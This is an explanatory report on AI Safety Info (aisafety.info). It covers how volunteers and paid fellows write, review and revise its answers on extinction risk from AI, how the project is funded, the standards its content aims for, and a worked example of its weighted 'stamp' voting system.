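# AI Safety Info: how volunteers write and review its answers, and how they are credited

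## What AI Safety Info is and who writes it

AI Safety Info is a free website, at aisafety.info, that answers questions about the risk of human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety research, started it, and volunteers and paid editors have written most of it. Each article, which the project calls an answer, addresses one question. Some answers introduce a basic idea, some summarise technical work, and others respond to an objection a sceptical reader might raise. The team says in *What is this site about?* that it aims to inform people about extinction risk without campaigning for any particular policy.

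The team wanted one link that people could send to almost anyone, including newcomers, doubters and people already hoping to work in the field. In *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, their early-2023 call for paid writers, the organisers argued that an ordinary page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) does this badly, because the list is either so long that readers can't find their question or so short that it isn't there. Their page instead opens with a few example questions, and when a reader clicks on one, the answer unfolds and related questions appear. A search box matches questions by meaning, and in 2023 a reader who found nothing could ask the editors to write a new answer. The answers are short and link to longer sources, so the site is partly a guide to what other people have written.

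The organisers also wanted the project to train its writers. Distillation, their word for condensing technical or scattered writing into a short explanation, makes the writer learn the material, and they hoped it would draw aspiring researchers into the field. In *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding application, the AISafety.info team acknowledged that the answers might never become good enough for a full launch. The team also worried that a reader might come away convinced that AI is powerful but not that it is hard to control, and then make worse decisions than before.

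### From a wiki to Google documents

The project developed on the Discord server (a group chat space) that Miles runs for viewers of his channel. An organiser wrote in early 2023 that the team had been building towards the platform for three years, so the work began around 2020. The call for writers also went beyond Miles's audience. According to the index page *Rob Miles*, the blog Astral Codex Ten carried a notice in early 2022 that he needed volunteers for a project explaining AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

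The site's older name, Stampy, comes from a thought experiment about a "stamp maximizer", a machine built to collect as many postage stamps as it can. Once it is capable enough, it turns everything within reach into stamps, including people. The thought experiment illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal can become deadly when a very capable system pursues it without limit.

The slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), from a talk that April, use the name Stampy for a bot on the Discord server, the website's software and an experimental chatbot. Some people told the team that a site with that name would not look serious enough, so the developers built a more serious-looking version of the same pages at the address Alignment.Wiki before settling on aisafety.info. *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 1* (2023), also from April, still described Stampy as the site's "more playful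 clone".

At first the volunteers kept all their questions and answers on a wiki. In one trial, four members of EA NTNU, a student group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology with ties to the effective altruism movement, worked on the wiki for three hours a week over six weeks. All four were very new to AI. They wrote and organised questions and answers during the group's regular work evenings, and the project's developers added features after seeing how the students used the software.

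The students reported that they found this way of learning more engaging and put more into it as a result. The organisers concluded that anyone willing to learn could do the same, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four people judging their own experience, with no comparison group. The result also concerns how the students felt about the work, so it does little to show whether beginners write accurate answers, which is what a reader of the site would want to know. Still, the project went on recruiting beginners. In its notice for a writing event in August 2023, *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)*, the project told people that they did not need much technical knowledge, since some of the questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety.

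By then the wiki was gone. Mateusz Bagiński, a volunteer with some software engineering skills who joined in September 2022, writes on AISafety.info's *Volunteer* page that he helped move all the articles into Google Docs. The call for paid writers in early 2023 already offered applicants access to individual "docs". According to the April 2023 slides, the curated questions and answers were in Google documents and Coda, an online tool that combines documents with database tables. The move therefore probably happened in the winter of 2022–23.

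Since the move, each answer has had its own Google document, and a table in Coda has listed the questions and the progress of each. This made things simpler for casual contributors. In October 2023, a reader could click an edit button in the corner of any published answer to open its document and comment there, with or without a Google account.

### Who did what in 2023

Readers who left a comment or requested an answer were the least involved contributors. In April 2023 the project invited requests on any question about AI safety, basic or advanced, and promised that one of its writers would work on it.

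In early 2023, people became volunteer editors by joining Miles's Discord, going to the editing channel and signing up to the team. Anyone could suggest changes to any document. Editors could also ask for direct access to particular documents, or earn the right to edit all of them. The organisers held weekly calls for new people and kept a virtual office where editors could work alongside each other. When an editor thought an answer was ready, a reviewer looked at it before publication.

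A separate group of volunteers wrote the software in their free time. Bagiński worked several hours a week for about a year, when he had time, on the move to Google Docs and on making the chatbot run better. The project seems to have had too few people working on software. In October 2023 the organisers were planning a redesign of the site and said, in effect, that it would happen sooner if a reader of their post took charge of it.

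The 2023 funding application lists Steven Kaas as leader of the paid writers and describes a community manager known as plex as "the glue holding the project together" for the previous two and a half years. Chris Canal, who had a background in software management and machine learning, was to lead the developers. Miles was to be quality control manager, and the team was holding back its push for publicity until he thought the answers were good enough.

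AISafety.info describes its team to visitors as "specialists and volunteers", without specifying who is paid. In an undated note in the working document for that same answer, AISafety.info planned a further page, linked from the footer, about who writes and funds the site. The page was to mention that the project has paid editors as well as volunteers.

### The Distillation Fellowship

The pay came mainly through the Distillation Fellowship, which the project launched in early 2023. It offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Candidates spent the weeks before 6 March publicly writing and improving answers as volunteers, then submitted a form pointing to their work. The organisers looked for consistently good content, useful feedback to other writers, and inventive help with the project as a whole, such as running co-working sessions or bringing in other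 applicants. They measured the usefulness of feedback partly by the "stamps" that contributors awarded one another on Discord.

The organisers did not quite say why a volunteer project started paying editors. The closest they came was at the end of the 2023 call, where they thanked Rick Schwall of a funder named Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens for "reaching out and funding this program". That wording suggests that the funder offered the money. The team had good reason to accept. Before the fellowship, the organisers had been telling people that they had a lot more to write before the site was ready for a wide audience, and Miles's YouTube channel could send it a very large one as soon as it was ready.

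A second round ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023, at the same pay and with at least five places. Kaas announced it in *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon (June 16-18)*, together with a three-day writing event open to anyone. The event served as the entrance test and also gave the project a batch of new drafts. The project chose fellows mainly for writing good articles and helping other people with theirs. There was also $2,200 in prize money, including $200 for a serious entry picked at random.

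Two grants paid for this work: about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. AISafety.info told prospective donors that both were for writing fellowships. Five fellows for three months cost $37,500, so the grants would cover two rounds with about $25,000 left over. Lightspeed Grants, another funder, had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship. A larger request to Lightspeed for the software team had failed, which helps explain why the project had paid staff for writing in 2023 but relied on people coding in their spare time.

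### How big the site was

In October 2023, after the two fellowships, the project announced the site on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in what it called a soft launch. Readers of these two discussion sites know the subject well, and the project asked them to find mistakes before Miles sent his YouTube audience to the new site. It had 280 live answers at the time, with hundreds more in draft, and this is still the latest dated count.

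Traffic was modest. An organiser put it at about 20,000 unique visitors a month in mid-2023. That total combines the site's several addresses, so it may count some people twice. Around the time of the soft launch, Kaas reported 15,000 for the previous 30 days but added that this was not much of a guide to longer-term traffic. The team had not been trying to attract readers, apart from posting a few links. Neither figure measures how many visitors finished an answer or acted on it.

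### Money and volunteers since then

The project later ran short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated fundraising appeal by Stampy's AI Safety Info, opened with "Stampy is about to die." The team was down to a "skeleton crew" and spending $6,000 a month, half its usual $12,000 or so. (Five fellows on the 2023 terms would have cost $12,500 a month, though the appeal doesn't break down the spending.) The team asked for $40,000, which it estimated would last three or four months. That implies a return to the old rate of spending. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395.

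The order of priorities in the appeal had changed since 2023. The team committed to finishing a video with Miles and a better chatbot, good enough to satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. New articles came last on the list of what it would do with more funding, after short videos, translations and outreach events. The main donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info links to the appeal but still has the older pitch that donations will pay for more distillation fellowships. The two texts are hard to reconcile, and the page has no dates for any past or planned fellowship.

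The project also seems to seek a narrower range of help from volunteers than it once did. In June 2023 Kaas was inviting volunteer editors and coders. AISafety.com, a separate site that collects resources for people in the field, has a list of *Volunteer projects*. The version of 24 March 2026 lists AI Safety Info as active, with Algon as the contact and a single request, that people make suggestions on existing articles through the Google Doc link on each one. The entry has no request for new answers or for work on the site's code, although two other projects on the list need programmers. The collection of alignment research that the chatbot searches needs a maintainer, and the developer of a new bot for Miles's Discord is looking for a successor.

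AISafety.info's *How can I contribute to AI safety as a volunteer?* still suggested in June 2026 that people help with writing for the site as well as feedback, so one short listing shouldn't be given too much weight. Miles's Discord remains the place for discussing the site's development and content, and AISafety.com's list *In-person AI safety communities* rated the server "very active" on 30 March 2026. The team was also reconsidering its direction in March. A copy of the front page stored on 20 March by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, opens with a request for visitors to fill in a three-minute survey about the project's strategy and priorities.

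## How a question becomes a published answer

For the June 2023 write-a-thon, the organisers at AISafety.info wrote participants step-by-step instructions for answering a question. Some steps applied only to that weekend, while others were the project's usual practice. The document was unfinished, and the organisers put "??" next to anything they hadn't settled and described some arrangements as only probable. It is good evidence of how they meant the work to go in mid-2023, though less so of what people did.

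### From a search to a draft

The organisers used Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its environment, as their example. Someone who wanted to write about them first searched for the phrase on aisafety.info. No live article came up, so the person clicked "I'm asking something else", and the site listed matching articles still in progress. Each had an edit button that opened its Google document.

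Drafts were therefore never really private. They were not listed among the live answers, but anyone who reached the second list could open one, whether or not a reviewer had looked at it.

Participants could also pick from a short list of suggestions or go through the full list of questions in Coda. The organisers encouraged people who knew a subject well to write about it. They wanted anyone with a new question to ask on Discord whether it suited the site before starting to write. If a question had no document yet, the participant asked for one on Discord.

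Readers also added questions to the list. According to *Day-End Demo Summaries*, patcon's undated notes from an effective altruism hackathon, if a visitor rejected every match the search offered, the software could save the question, and the Stampy bot would later put it to people on Discord. In January 2026, *Stampy UI*, which the site's developers publish under the name StampyAI, still documented a table for "Incoming questions". It explained how to connect the site to that table, but not who reads the questions or how often.

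### What the document holds and what the table holds

The working document for *What is this site about?* illustrates the layout. The answer comes first, followed by two empty sections, "Alternative phrasings" and "Related", and then "Scratchpad", where AISafety.info's editors have left notes to each other. One note records that a contributor called Murphant had noticed an overlap with another answer, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?". This is useful to an editor deciding whether to merge the two answers, though not to a reader of the finished page.

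The team also keeps a document for testing how the website handles formatting, with all the headings filled in. The alternative phrasings are other ways of asking the same question, presumably so that the search can match more of the wordings readers use. "Related" holds links to other answers. Steven Kaas, who led the paid writers, told a reader in the comments on AISafety.info's *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* that these are the questions that appear next when someone opens an answer. Some documents also have a glossary section, with a short definition for the site to display wherever the term appears in other answers. The software should remove the Scratchpad before publication.

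StampyAI's *Stampy parser utils* describes Coda as the project's central database. Coda detects each new Google document and adds a row for it to a table of answers, but it picks up only the file's metadata, not its text. A separate program copies the text across and reformats it. The website reads the answers from Coda and keeps a temporary copy so that pages load quickly. Coda also stores how many readers marked an answer as helpful.

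The developers explain in their notes on the site's code that they use this roundabout route because visitors can suggest changes in Google Docs for the editors to review. StampyAI still described this route, from Google Docs through Coda to the site, in the version of those notes last updated in January 2026, so this part of the system has outlasted the 2023 events.

### Statuses and claims

Each question in the Coda table had a status. In June 2023 the organisers let new authors take any question marked "Not started", "In progress" or "Bulletpoint sketch". AISafety.info's announcement of the event had pointed people to the "Not started" questions. The organisers didn't define the other two labels, though a bulletpoint sketch was presumably an outline that still had to be written up as prose.

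A participant could take over an existing document if no other participant had claimed it and nobody had done significant work on it recently. The length of that period was one of the unsettled points, and the text still reads "?? month". The new author could move an old draft below the Scratchpad line and start again. Other editors could still find the earlier work there, and it would stay out of the published answer if the software worked as intended.

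The last stage was "live on site". The organisers named no status between a bulletpoint sketch and that stage, and neither did the developers in their published notes, so it is unclear whether an answer waiting for a reviewer had its own label.

A participant claimed a document by entering it in a shared table and leaving a comment on the document itself. That person became its main author, who submitted the text and had the final say over it. The organisers expected to give the main author edit access and let everyone else comment or make suggestions. A suggestion in Google Docs appears as a marked change until someone with edit access accepts it into the text. AISafety.info also allowed joint entries, but warned in the announcement that they made it harder to assign credit.

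These were rules for a competition, and a footnote limited even the author's final say to the event, because the project might change the text further if it later published the answer. People who found the document system an obstacle could write in a shared event folder instead and work out later how to fit the answer into the system. For the August event, the organisers, posting as leillustrations and Stampy, again wanted one person in charge of each entry. For the October event, announced in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (2023), they again had participants choose questions and answer them in Google documents.

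Outside the events, editing rights depended more on the person than on the document. Some editors had earned the right to edit everything, so several people might be able to change the same answer directly. The project had a separate editing guide for this ordinary work, and the organisers told participants in June that parts of it did not apply to them.

### Feedback first, then a reviewer

Authors used Discord to take an answer from draft to publication. In its June instructions, AISafety.info advised them to open a thread for their article in the editing channel, so that there was one place for discussion besides the document. To get comments, authors tagged the feedback role, which notified the people who had signed up for it. They were to tag the reviewer role only if, after getting a lot of feedback, they were "highly confident in the article".

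That order makes sense for a project with many beginners. Another volunteer can point out a confusing paragraph or a missing link, so a reviewer spends less time on problems others could have caught. But the order also relies heavily on the author's judgement, so a hesitant newcomer could hold back a sound article indefinitely, and an overconfident one could call a reviewer too soon.

The organisers described tagging these two roles as the usual way to get an article onto the site. Tagging was optional during the write-a-thon because they mostly weren't trying to publish anything that weekend. Participants could stop once they had submitted a finished article through the form, even though it was not close to being published. The organisers did not tell participants how someone became a reviewer, what a reviewer checked, or whether one reviewer's approval was enough.

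Arbital, an earlier platform for collaborative explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, defined the reviewer's job more explicitly. Its reviewers approved or rejected new pages and edits to existing ones, and they promoted contributors to trusted editors. Arbital expected them to know enough about a subject to recognise when they needed a second opinion. They also graded pages for quality. The lowest grade was "Stub", which suggests that Arbital could publish a rough page with a label warning readers about its quality. In AI Safety Info's June 2023 instructions, by contrast, an answer was either live or still in progress.

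### Changing an answer that is already live

Readers could still comment on an answer's document after it was published. At the soft launch in October 2023, the AISafety.info team promised that editors would process these comments. Its list of what it wanted to know started with where the answers were factually or logically wrong, "especially in non-obvious ways". The team also offered to hold calls with experts about the site's coverage of their fields.

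Some feedback arrived elsewhere, and an editor had to carry it over. One LessWrong reader objected that the introduction described AI systems as increasingly capable without explaining what they were capable of. Kaas agreed that the section could take a bit more text and more links. The same reader complained that the site underlined a glossary term every time it appeared, and Kaas said he would pass that on. In another exchange, Steven K (his LessWrong name) replied that he had made a note on the entry's document and that the team would update it. These replies show that someone read and sorted the comments, though they don't establish that any correction reached the site.

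To keep comments from being forgotten, the program that copies text into Coda can also post to a Discord channel when a question has unresolved comments. StampyAI lists this as an optional setting, and an editor still has to act on the notice.

A bug has also put suggested edits on the site without an editor's approval at least once. AISafety.info's formatting test document lists it as a known bug. When a suggested change to a link extended into the text after the link, the suggested words appeared on the site. The document includes a test so that developers can check for the problem.

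People with edit access seem to have been able to make changes more freely. The developers describe in their notes how the program copies the current text of a document, and they mention no second approval for changes to a published answer. If that is the whole procedure, the reviewer checked an answer only once, before it was published, and its quality afterward depended on whom the project trusted with edit rights.

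The site was still inviting people to suggest changes in spring 2026, according to its entry in *Volunteer projects*. It is less clear whether people writing new answers still use the feedback and reviewer roles, because the descriptions of those roles date from 2023.

### Review first, compared with an open wiki

According to its organisers in 2023, AI Safety Info did its main check of an answer before publication, whereas on an open wiki such as Wikipedia, most edits appear at once and other people correct them later. The old Stampy wiki also differed somewhat from an open encyclopedia, because the interactive page for readers was a separate prototype, according to *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*.

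Reviewing answers before publication suits a site meant to give newcomers and sceptics one reliable link. These readers are poorly placed to spot a bad answer and may not come back to see it corrected. Review also lets the project accept work from beginners without publishing every first attempt. The drawback is that a useful draft, which would be online the same day on a wiki, can sit unread, and its author may stop contributing in the meantime.

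Work could pile up when drafts had no author, authors were waiting for feedback, or finished articles were waiting for a reviewer. The same small group of editors also had to deal with comments on live answers, which left less time for drafts. Hundreds of drafts were still unpublished at the soft launch.

Review was not the only cause of the delay. By design, the write-a-thons produced drafts faster than the project tried to publish them. Volunteers also start articles and leave them, apparently often enough that the project needed a rule for taking over old drafts. The figure of "hundreds" doesn't separate finished articles awaiting a reviewer from a few abandoned bullet points, so there is no way to tell how much of the delay came from review.

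In its 2023 funding application, the AISafety.info team planned for human-written answers to cover the most common questions and a chatbot to handle the rest. The chatbot searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety, passes the relevant extracts to a language model, and shows the reader the model's summary with links to the sources. Unlike a written answer, the summary isn't reviewed before the reader sees it. In *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the team warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check the sources when in doubt.

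The team waited for Rob Miles's approval before promoting the site as a whole, but individual answers could be published without it. In mid-2023, an organiser said the team would promote the site first on LessWrong and then in Miles's videos. Hundreds of answers were live before the team sought a wide audience.

The LessWrong announcement that October suggests Miles was satisfied enough for the first step, although the team didn't mention his approval there. AISafety.info planned to take the second step only after using readers' comments to improve the answers.

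## What an answer must be: accurate, fair and easy to follow

For the June 2023 write-a-thon, AISafety.info told participants to read existing articles to see what to aim for, and to check its style guidelines for more detail. The standards described here come from the team's public statements and published answers, not from those guidelines.

### Scope

According to its answer on the site's purpose, AISafety.info is mainly about dangers "at the scale of human extinction". These dangers come from future AI systems that can outsmart humans and that act in ways their designers and users did not intend. A biased hiring program doesn't qualify, since it already exists and can't wipe out humanity. A plague that an advanced AI designed on a terrorist's orders wouldn't qualify either, even if it killed everyone, because the AI would have done what its user wanted. In a footnote to *What is AI safety?*,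 the editors acknowledge that some people use "AI safety" more broadly, to include work on harms from current systems.

These limits describe the site's focus, but the editors still answer questions about other dangers. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a LessWrong post with text from about 2024, collects five answers, apparently the project's own, for readers who think the real concern is misuse, deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance or bias. On misuse, the writers compare AI to fire, which people can use to burn down a village but can also spread by accident and destroy a city. They want society to prevent both kinds of disaster. On surveillance, they accept that AI might help create a stable worldwide totalitarian state. This would be a serious danger, but it falls outside the site's main subject because people would have intended it.

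The writers set unemployment aside for another reason. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might outcompete many people for jobs, but it might also be able to kill everyone, so they concentrate on that risk. This is a good reason to rank extinction above lost jobs, but only for readers who already think somebody may build a superintelligence.

### Fairness

The AISafety.info team does not campaign for a policy, and it wants the site to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. The team says these researchers often disagree substantially, and when they do, it tries to represent all the major positions.

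The editors' promise covers disputes within the field, so they could keep it and still leave out people who think the whole field rests on a mistake. AISafety.info's answer to *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?* is a useful test, because many of the people who ask that question doubt that extinction is a serious prospect.

The editors begin by agreeing that bias is a real problem. They define it as systematic errors in data and algorithms that contribute to discrimination, and distinguish this from its statistical meaning. Eleven footnotes give examples, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition software misidentified Black people, and lower credit card limits for women with good credit scores. A reader worried about discrimination would learn something from the page.

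The editors argue that nobody has to choose between the two problems. They quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. They point out that some research helps with both, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. They say they focus on extinction because they see the dangers of superintelligence as "both imminent and of the greatest importance".

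Bengio's comparison works for a reader who accepts that the sea is going to rise. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* rejects the equivalent claim about AI, calling its potential to wipe out humanity "imagined" and present-day harms the real threat. It also says regulators should rely on research into those harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". AISafety.info replies that humanity can deal with both problems if it decides to, which is true but doesn't address the complaint that one is already distracting people from the other. The answer is courteous and well informed about bias, but it gives almost no argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which is the claim the objector rejects.

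One short answer can't cover everything, and the site has a section called "Objections and responses", to which PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* refers readers for more replies to common objections. But the same weakness appears in AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, which the team wrote to stand alone. It is the shorter of two introductions for the general public. AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request* (dated 5 May 2025 in LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials*) describes it as a 16-minute read for people who have no time for anything else on the subject.

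The AISafety.info writers give dissenters one sentence, reporting that some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks, is many decades away, and that others think we can control it like any other technology. They respond that nobody can reasonably dismiss the risk as a fringe concern when so many pioneers of the technology are worried. That shows the worry is respectable, but not that the dissenters are wrong about the timing or about control. The writers name eight worried experts and industry figures, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and no dissenters. They are also inconsistent about how divided the experts are. In the summary at the top, they write that experts "argue over whether we'll lose control", but just after the passage on dissent they describe a "growing consensus among experts".

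This may be partly because the team had a different aim for these introductions. It told LessWrong readers that it wanted the introductions to be "a frank presentation of our beliefs", which isn't the same as reflecting a field's range of opinion. In the longer one, AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, the writers say they will "explain and build a case for" existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

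None of this breaks the rule against advocacy, which covers only particular policies. Writers can argue as hard as they like that the danger is real. The team is more careful about policy. *A case for AI safety* reports that a growing group of people see slowing or stopping AI development as a necessary first step, and adds that nobody can currently enforce a pause across companies and countries. It ends with a hope for the "collective will to demand better safeguards", which is advocacy of a kind, though not for any specific measure.

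### Accuracy

In June 2023, the organisers described a typical answer as a few paragraphs with links to outside resources. The links matter more here than on many sites because the writers often weren't specialists and readers have little other reason to trust them.

*AI is advancing fast*, an article in AISafety.info's longer introduction, is a good example of careful sourcing. The writers report that spending on AI training grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. They credit these figures to the research group Epoch AI, note that they retrieved them in April 2025, and warn that the numbers will probably change.

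Multiplied together, however, the two rates mean that computing power grows about 3.5 times a year, while the Epoch AI page in the next footnote has "4-5x per year" in its title. The writers say the computing power behind the largest models of 2024 was billions of times the 2010 level. Over fourteen years, growth of 3.5 times a year would multiply computing power by only about 40 million, while 4.5 times a year would multiply it by about 1.4 billion. This needn't be a mistake, since the rates may cover different periods or training runs may have become longer. But a volunteer might miss a discrepancy that a specialist would notice, so offering calls with experts at the soft launch was a sensible way for the team to look for such problems.

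Facts also go out of date, and this article allows for that. It says that, as of April 2025, AI had made only modest progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of problems that are hard even for experts, and its writers joke that they haven't "checked in the past hour". It also tells LessWrong readers that the latest version is on the project's own site.

AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* cites surveys that "consistently report" a better-than-even chance of general AI before 2060, but doesn't date them. *A case for AI safety* reports that experts think companies may build general AI within the next decade. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the first will think there is much more time.

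The team has also looked for people to fact-check material other than its answers. In *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, melissasamworth (January 2025) asked on the project's behalf for comments on a script for the home page. She invited direct corrections and asked people who were already persuaded to send a survey to friends and family who weren't. Unpersuaded friends are good at spotting where an explanation is hard to follow, though they may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

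#### Drafts written by a language model

The organisers of the June 2023 event let participants use a large language model to write a first draft. Participants had to mark the draft with a comment and take responsibility for anything the model had made up. AISafety.info told people not to try this unless they knew the subject well enough to spot fabrications. It also warned that some of the team could see the questions people typed into the tool it suggested.

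The rule assigns responsibility correctly, but it fits awkwardly with a project that recruits beginners, because it excludes the people who would gain most from a machine-written draft. It also relies on authors to judge their own expertise. Authors told editors about a machine-written draft through a comment in the working document, but nobody was required to tell readers of the published answer.

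No later source shows whether the rule still applies or has become stricter or looser. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the old wording is a poor guide to current practice. AISafety.info says that its chatbot, Stampy, gives a "human-written answer" from the site when one exists and generates text only when there is no match. If writers used the 2023 rule as intended, some of those answers may have begun as a model's draft that a person then checked.

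### Ease of reading

The expanding format is meant to let the editors keep each answer short while readers open more explanation if they need it. The main text of the bias answer, for instance, is under 300 words. Its writers can mention superintelligence without explaining it, because readers who don't know the term can open another answer. This also saves other readers from having to skip an explanation. In the 2023 call for paid writers, the AISafety.info organisers called the effect a "tab explosion in one page".

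A short answer can have gaps that no link fills. The LessWrong reader who objected to the introduction at the soft launch ("Capable of what?") had read it line by line as if they knew nothing about AI. The second sentence predicted superhuman skill, and the reader wanted to know how a system would gain it. The reader thought a real newcomer would probably have given up by the third sentence, which was about disasters that might include human extinction. The reader added that the criticism wouldn't apply if the site was only for people who already understood the basics.

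Steven Kaas replied on AISafety.info's behalf that the site was for all audiences, so the editors had to balance the risks of leaving gaps in the justification, running too long, and covering too little to serve as an overview. The reader also wanted only the first instance of a glossary term underlined, but Kaas said that someone who met the term further down might then never realise it had a definition.

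Another reader found the format confusing. Closing an answer didn't close the answers that had opened beneath it, so the page became more and more cluttered, and the reader couldn't tell which question had led to which. Kaas agreed and said the team was already planning to change the format.

The editors rewrote the introduction. By April 2025, the short version of AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* said that current systems could "compose human-like text, play Go, write code, and model protein folding". These examples answer "Capable of what?" quite directly, although no source shows that the 2023 comment prompted the change. The short version still doesn't explain how AI would become superhuman. The longer introduction goes further. In *Human-level is not the limit*, the writers ask readers to imagine thousands or millions of supergeniuses sharing information instantly before telling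 them that people call this superintelligence.

That longer introduction has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, so length was a problem again. One person who replied to the May 2025 request said that people wouldn't finish if the team answered every objection, but that leaving out a reader's favourite objection would fail to persuade that reader. The commenter suggested sections that readers could open and close, which is close to what the site had offered from the start. The AISafety.info team agreed that the balance was hard and asked whether links to separate pages would do instead. The commenter thought links could help but would interrupt the reading more.

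The front page had also changed by March 2026. In 2023 it opened with example questions, but the copy kept with Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* entry opens with the claim that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Two links follow, one for readers who ask "Wait, AI will do what?" and one for those who "need more arguments". Readers can ask the chatbot further down the page their own questions.

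## Stamps: votes weighted by the voter's standing

Volunteers on Rob Miles's Discord server also wrote replies to comments on his YouTube videos, and they voted on which replies were good enough to post by adding an emoji reaction called a stamp. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info*, last edited on 2 February 2026, the Stampy bot brought interesting YouTube comments into Discord for members to discuss. Once a suggested reply had enough stamps, the bot could post it on YouTube as an official response from the channel.

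Members gained standing by receiving stamps, and the higher a member's standing, the more the stamps they gave counted. Longterm Wiki compares this to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. Weighting the votes makes sense for replies that go out in the channel's name, because with a plain count, a few dozen new members could have the bot post whatever they liked.

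Longterm Wiki's account has no footnotes, and it doesn't give the number of stamps a reply needed, the formula for a member's standing, or any rule about who could give a stamp. It also describes the weighting in two ways that don't quite agree. In one place, people "with more stamps have more voting power", and in another, a vote's weight is proportional to the voter's reputation. These differ because, under a PageRank-style method, someone can have many stamps but no reputation.

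No source shows that stamps ever decided whether an answer went live on the website. In mid-2023, authors asked a reviewer to decide that. The page's summary calls the voting a form of "answer quality control", but the body mentions a threshold only for YouTube replies. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, which invited students to write for the old wiki, doesn't mention stamps. Stamps did count towards fellowship applications in early 2023, so a volunteer with many stamps had a better chance of a paid place.

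It is also unclear whether members still use stamps. Longterm Wiki describes the scheme in the present tense but doesn't date any votes or replies. The latest dated evidence that anyone was counting stamps is the fellowship call of early 2023.

### How the score works

The difficulty with weighting votes by standing is that standing itself comes from votes. To know how much A's stamp is worth, we need A's score, which depends on the scores of the people who stamped A, and so on. One way out is to pick a starting person, hold that person's score at 1, and work out everyone else's from there. The formula below illustrates this general method, and the bot's own arithmetic may differ:

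score of P = g × the sum, over everyone who stamped P, of (voter's score × share of the voter's stamps that went to P)

The discount g is a number between 0 and 1, so standing shrinks each time it passes from one person to the next. Longterm Wiki doesn't say whether the bot had a particular person from whom standing started. Miles would be an obvious choice, since the replies came from his channel.

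On an invented server with g = 0.8, R is the starting person and gives three stamps to A and one to B. A gives two to B and two to C, and B gives one to C. D and E, whom nobody else has stamped, give each other 100 stamps.

A received three of R's four stamps, so A scores 0.8 × 1 × 3/4 = 0.6. B gets 0.2 from R's remaining stamp and 0.8 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.24 from A, for a total of 0.44. C gets the same 0.24 from A, plus 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.352 from B, who stamped only C. C's total is 0.592, almost as high as A's, though R never stamped C. D's score is 0.8 times E's and E's is 0.8 times D's, so both scores are zero.

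Now suppose A also gives D one stamp.

| Person | Stamps held at first | Score at first | Score after A stamps D |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.44 | 0.392 |
| C | 3 | 0.592 | 0.506 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0.267 |
| E | 100 | 0 | 0.213 |

A has now given five stamps, so D's share is one fifth, worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.096. D's score would stay at 0.096 if D had never stamped anyone, or had stamped only people who didn't stamp back. But D passes standing to E, who passes most of it back, so the pair end up with 0.48 between them, five times what D received from A.

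The bot would need another step to turn these scores into a decision about a YouTube reply. Suppose it added up the scores of everyone who stamped the reply and posted it if the total reached 1 (also an invented figure). R could approve a reply alone. At first, any two of A, B and C could approve one together, but D and E could not, even if a thousand new members also stamped it. After A's stamp to D, A could get a reply posted with only D and E's help, since 0.6 + 0.48 is 1.08.

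### What the weighting resists

The method is good at preventing people from gaining influence through volume alone. D and E would have scored zero even with a million stamps each, because none of their standing traced back to R, and opening more accounts wouldn't have helped them. Heavy voters get no advantage either, because A's stamps pass on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in total, however many A hands out. On many sites, people who skim and vote on everything have far more say than people who read slowly. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021), a proposal for changing how LessWrong scores posts, includes this among its complaints about ordinary voting.

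This protection depends on having a starting person, which a "PageRank-style" system doesn't necessarily have. In the usual version of PageRank, every page gets a small amount of rank before any links count. If everyone on the invented server started with 0.2, and R had no special position, the original stamps would give D and E, the two people trading stamps, the most powerful votes on the server, with a score of 1 each. C would come next with 0.62, and R would be last with 0.2.

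LessWrong's actual system in 2021 was cruder. An ordinary vote counted double once the voter had 1,000 points of karma, the site's score for contributions. Two accounts could in principle both reach that score by voting for each other, although moderators might notice.

Even with a starting person, the method does little against a group once someone with standing has stamped one of its members. One careless stamp from A was enough to raise the scores of both D and E. The size of their gain depends heavily on g. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the same stamp would raise D's score to about 0.64, above B's and not far below A's 0.675. With no discount, there would be no solution, because D and E would push each other's scores up without limit.

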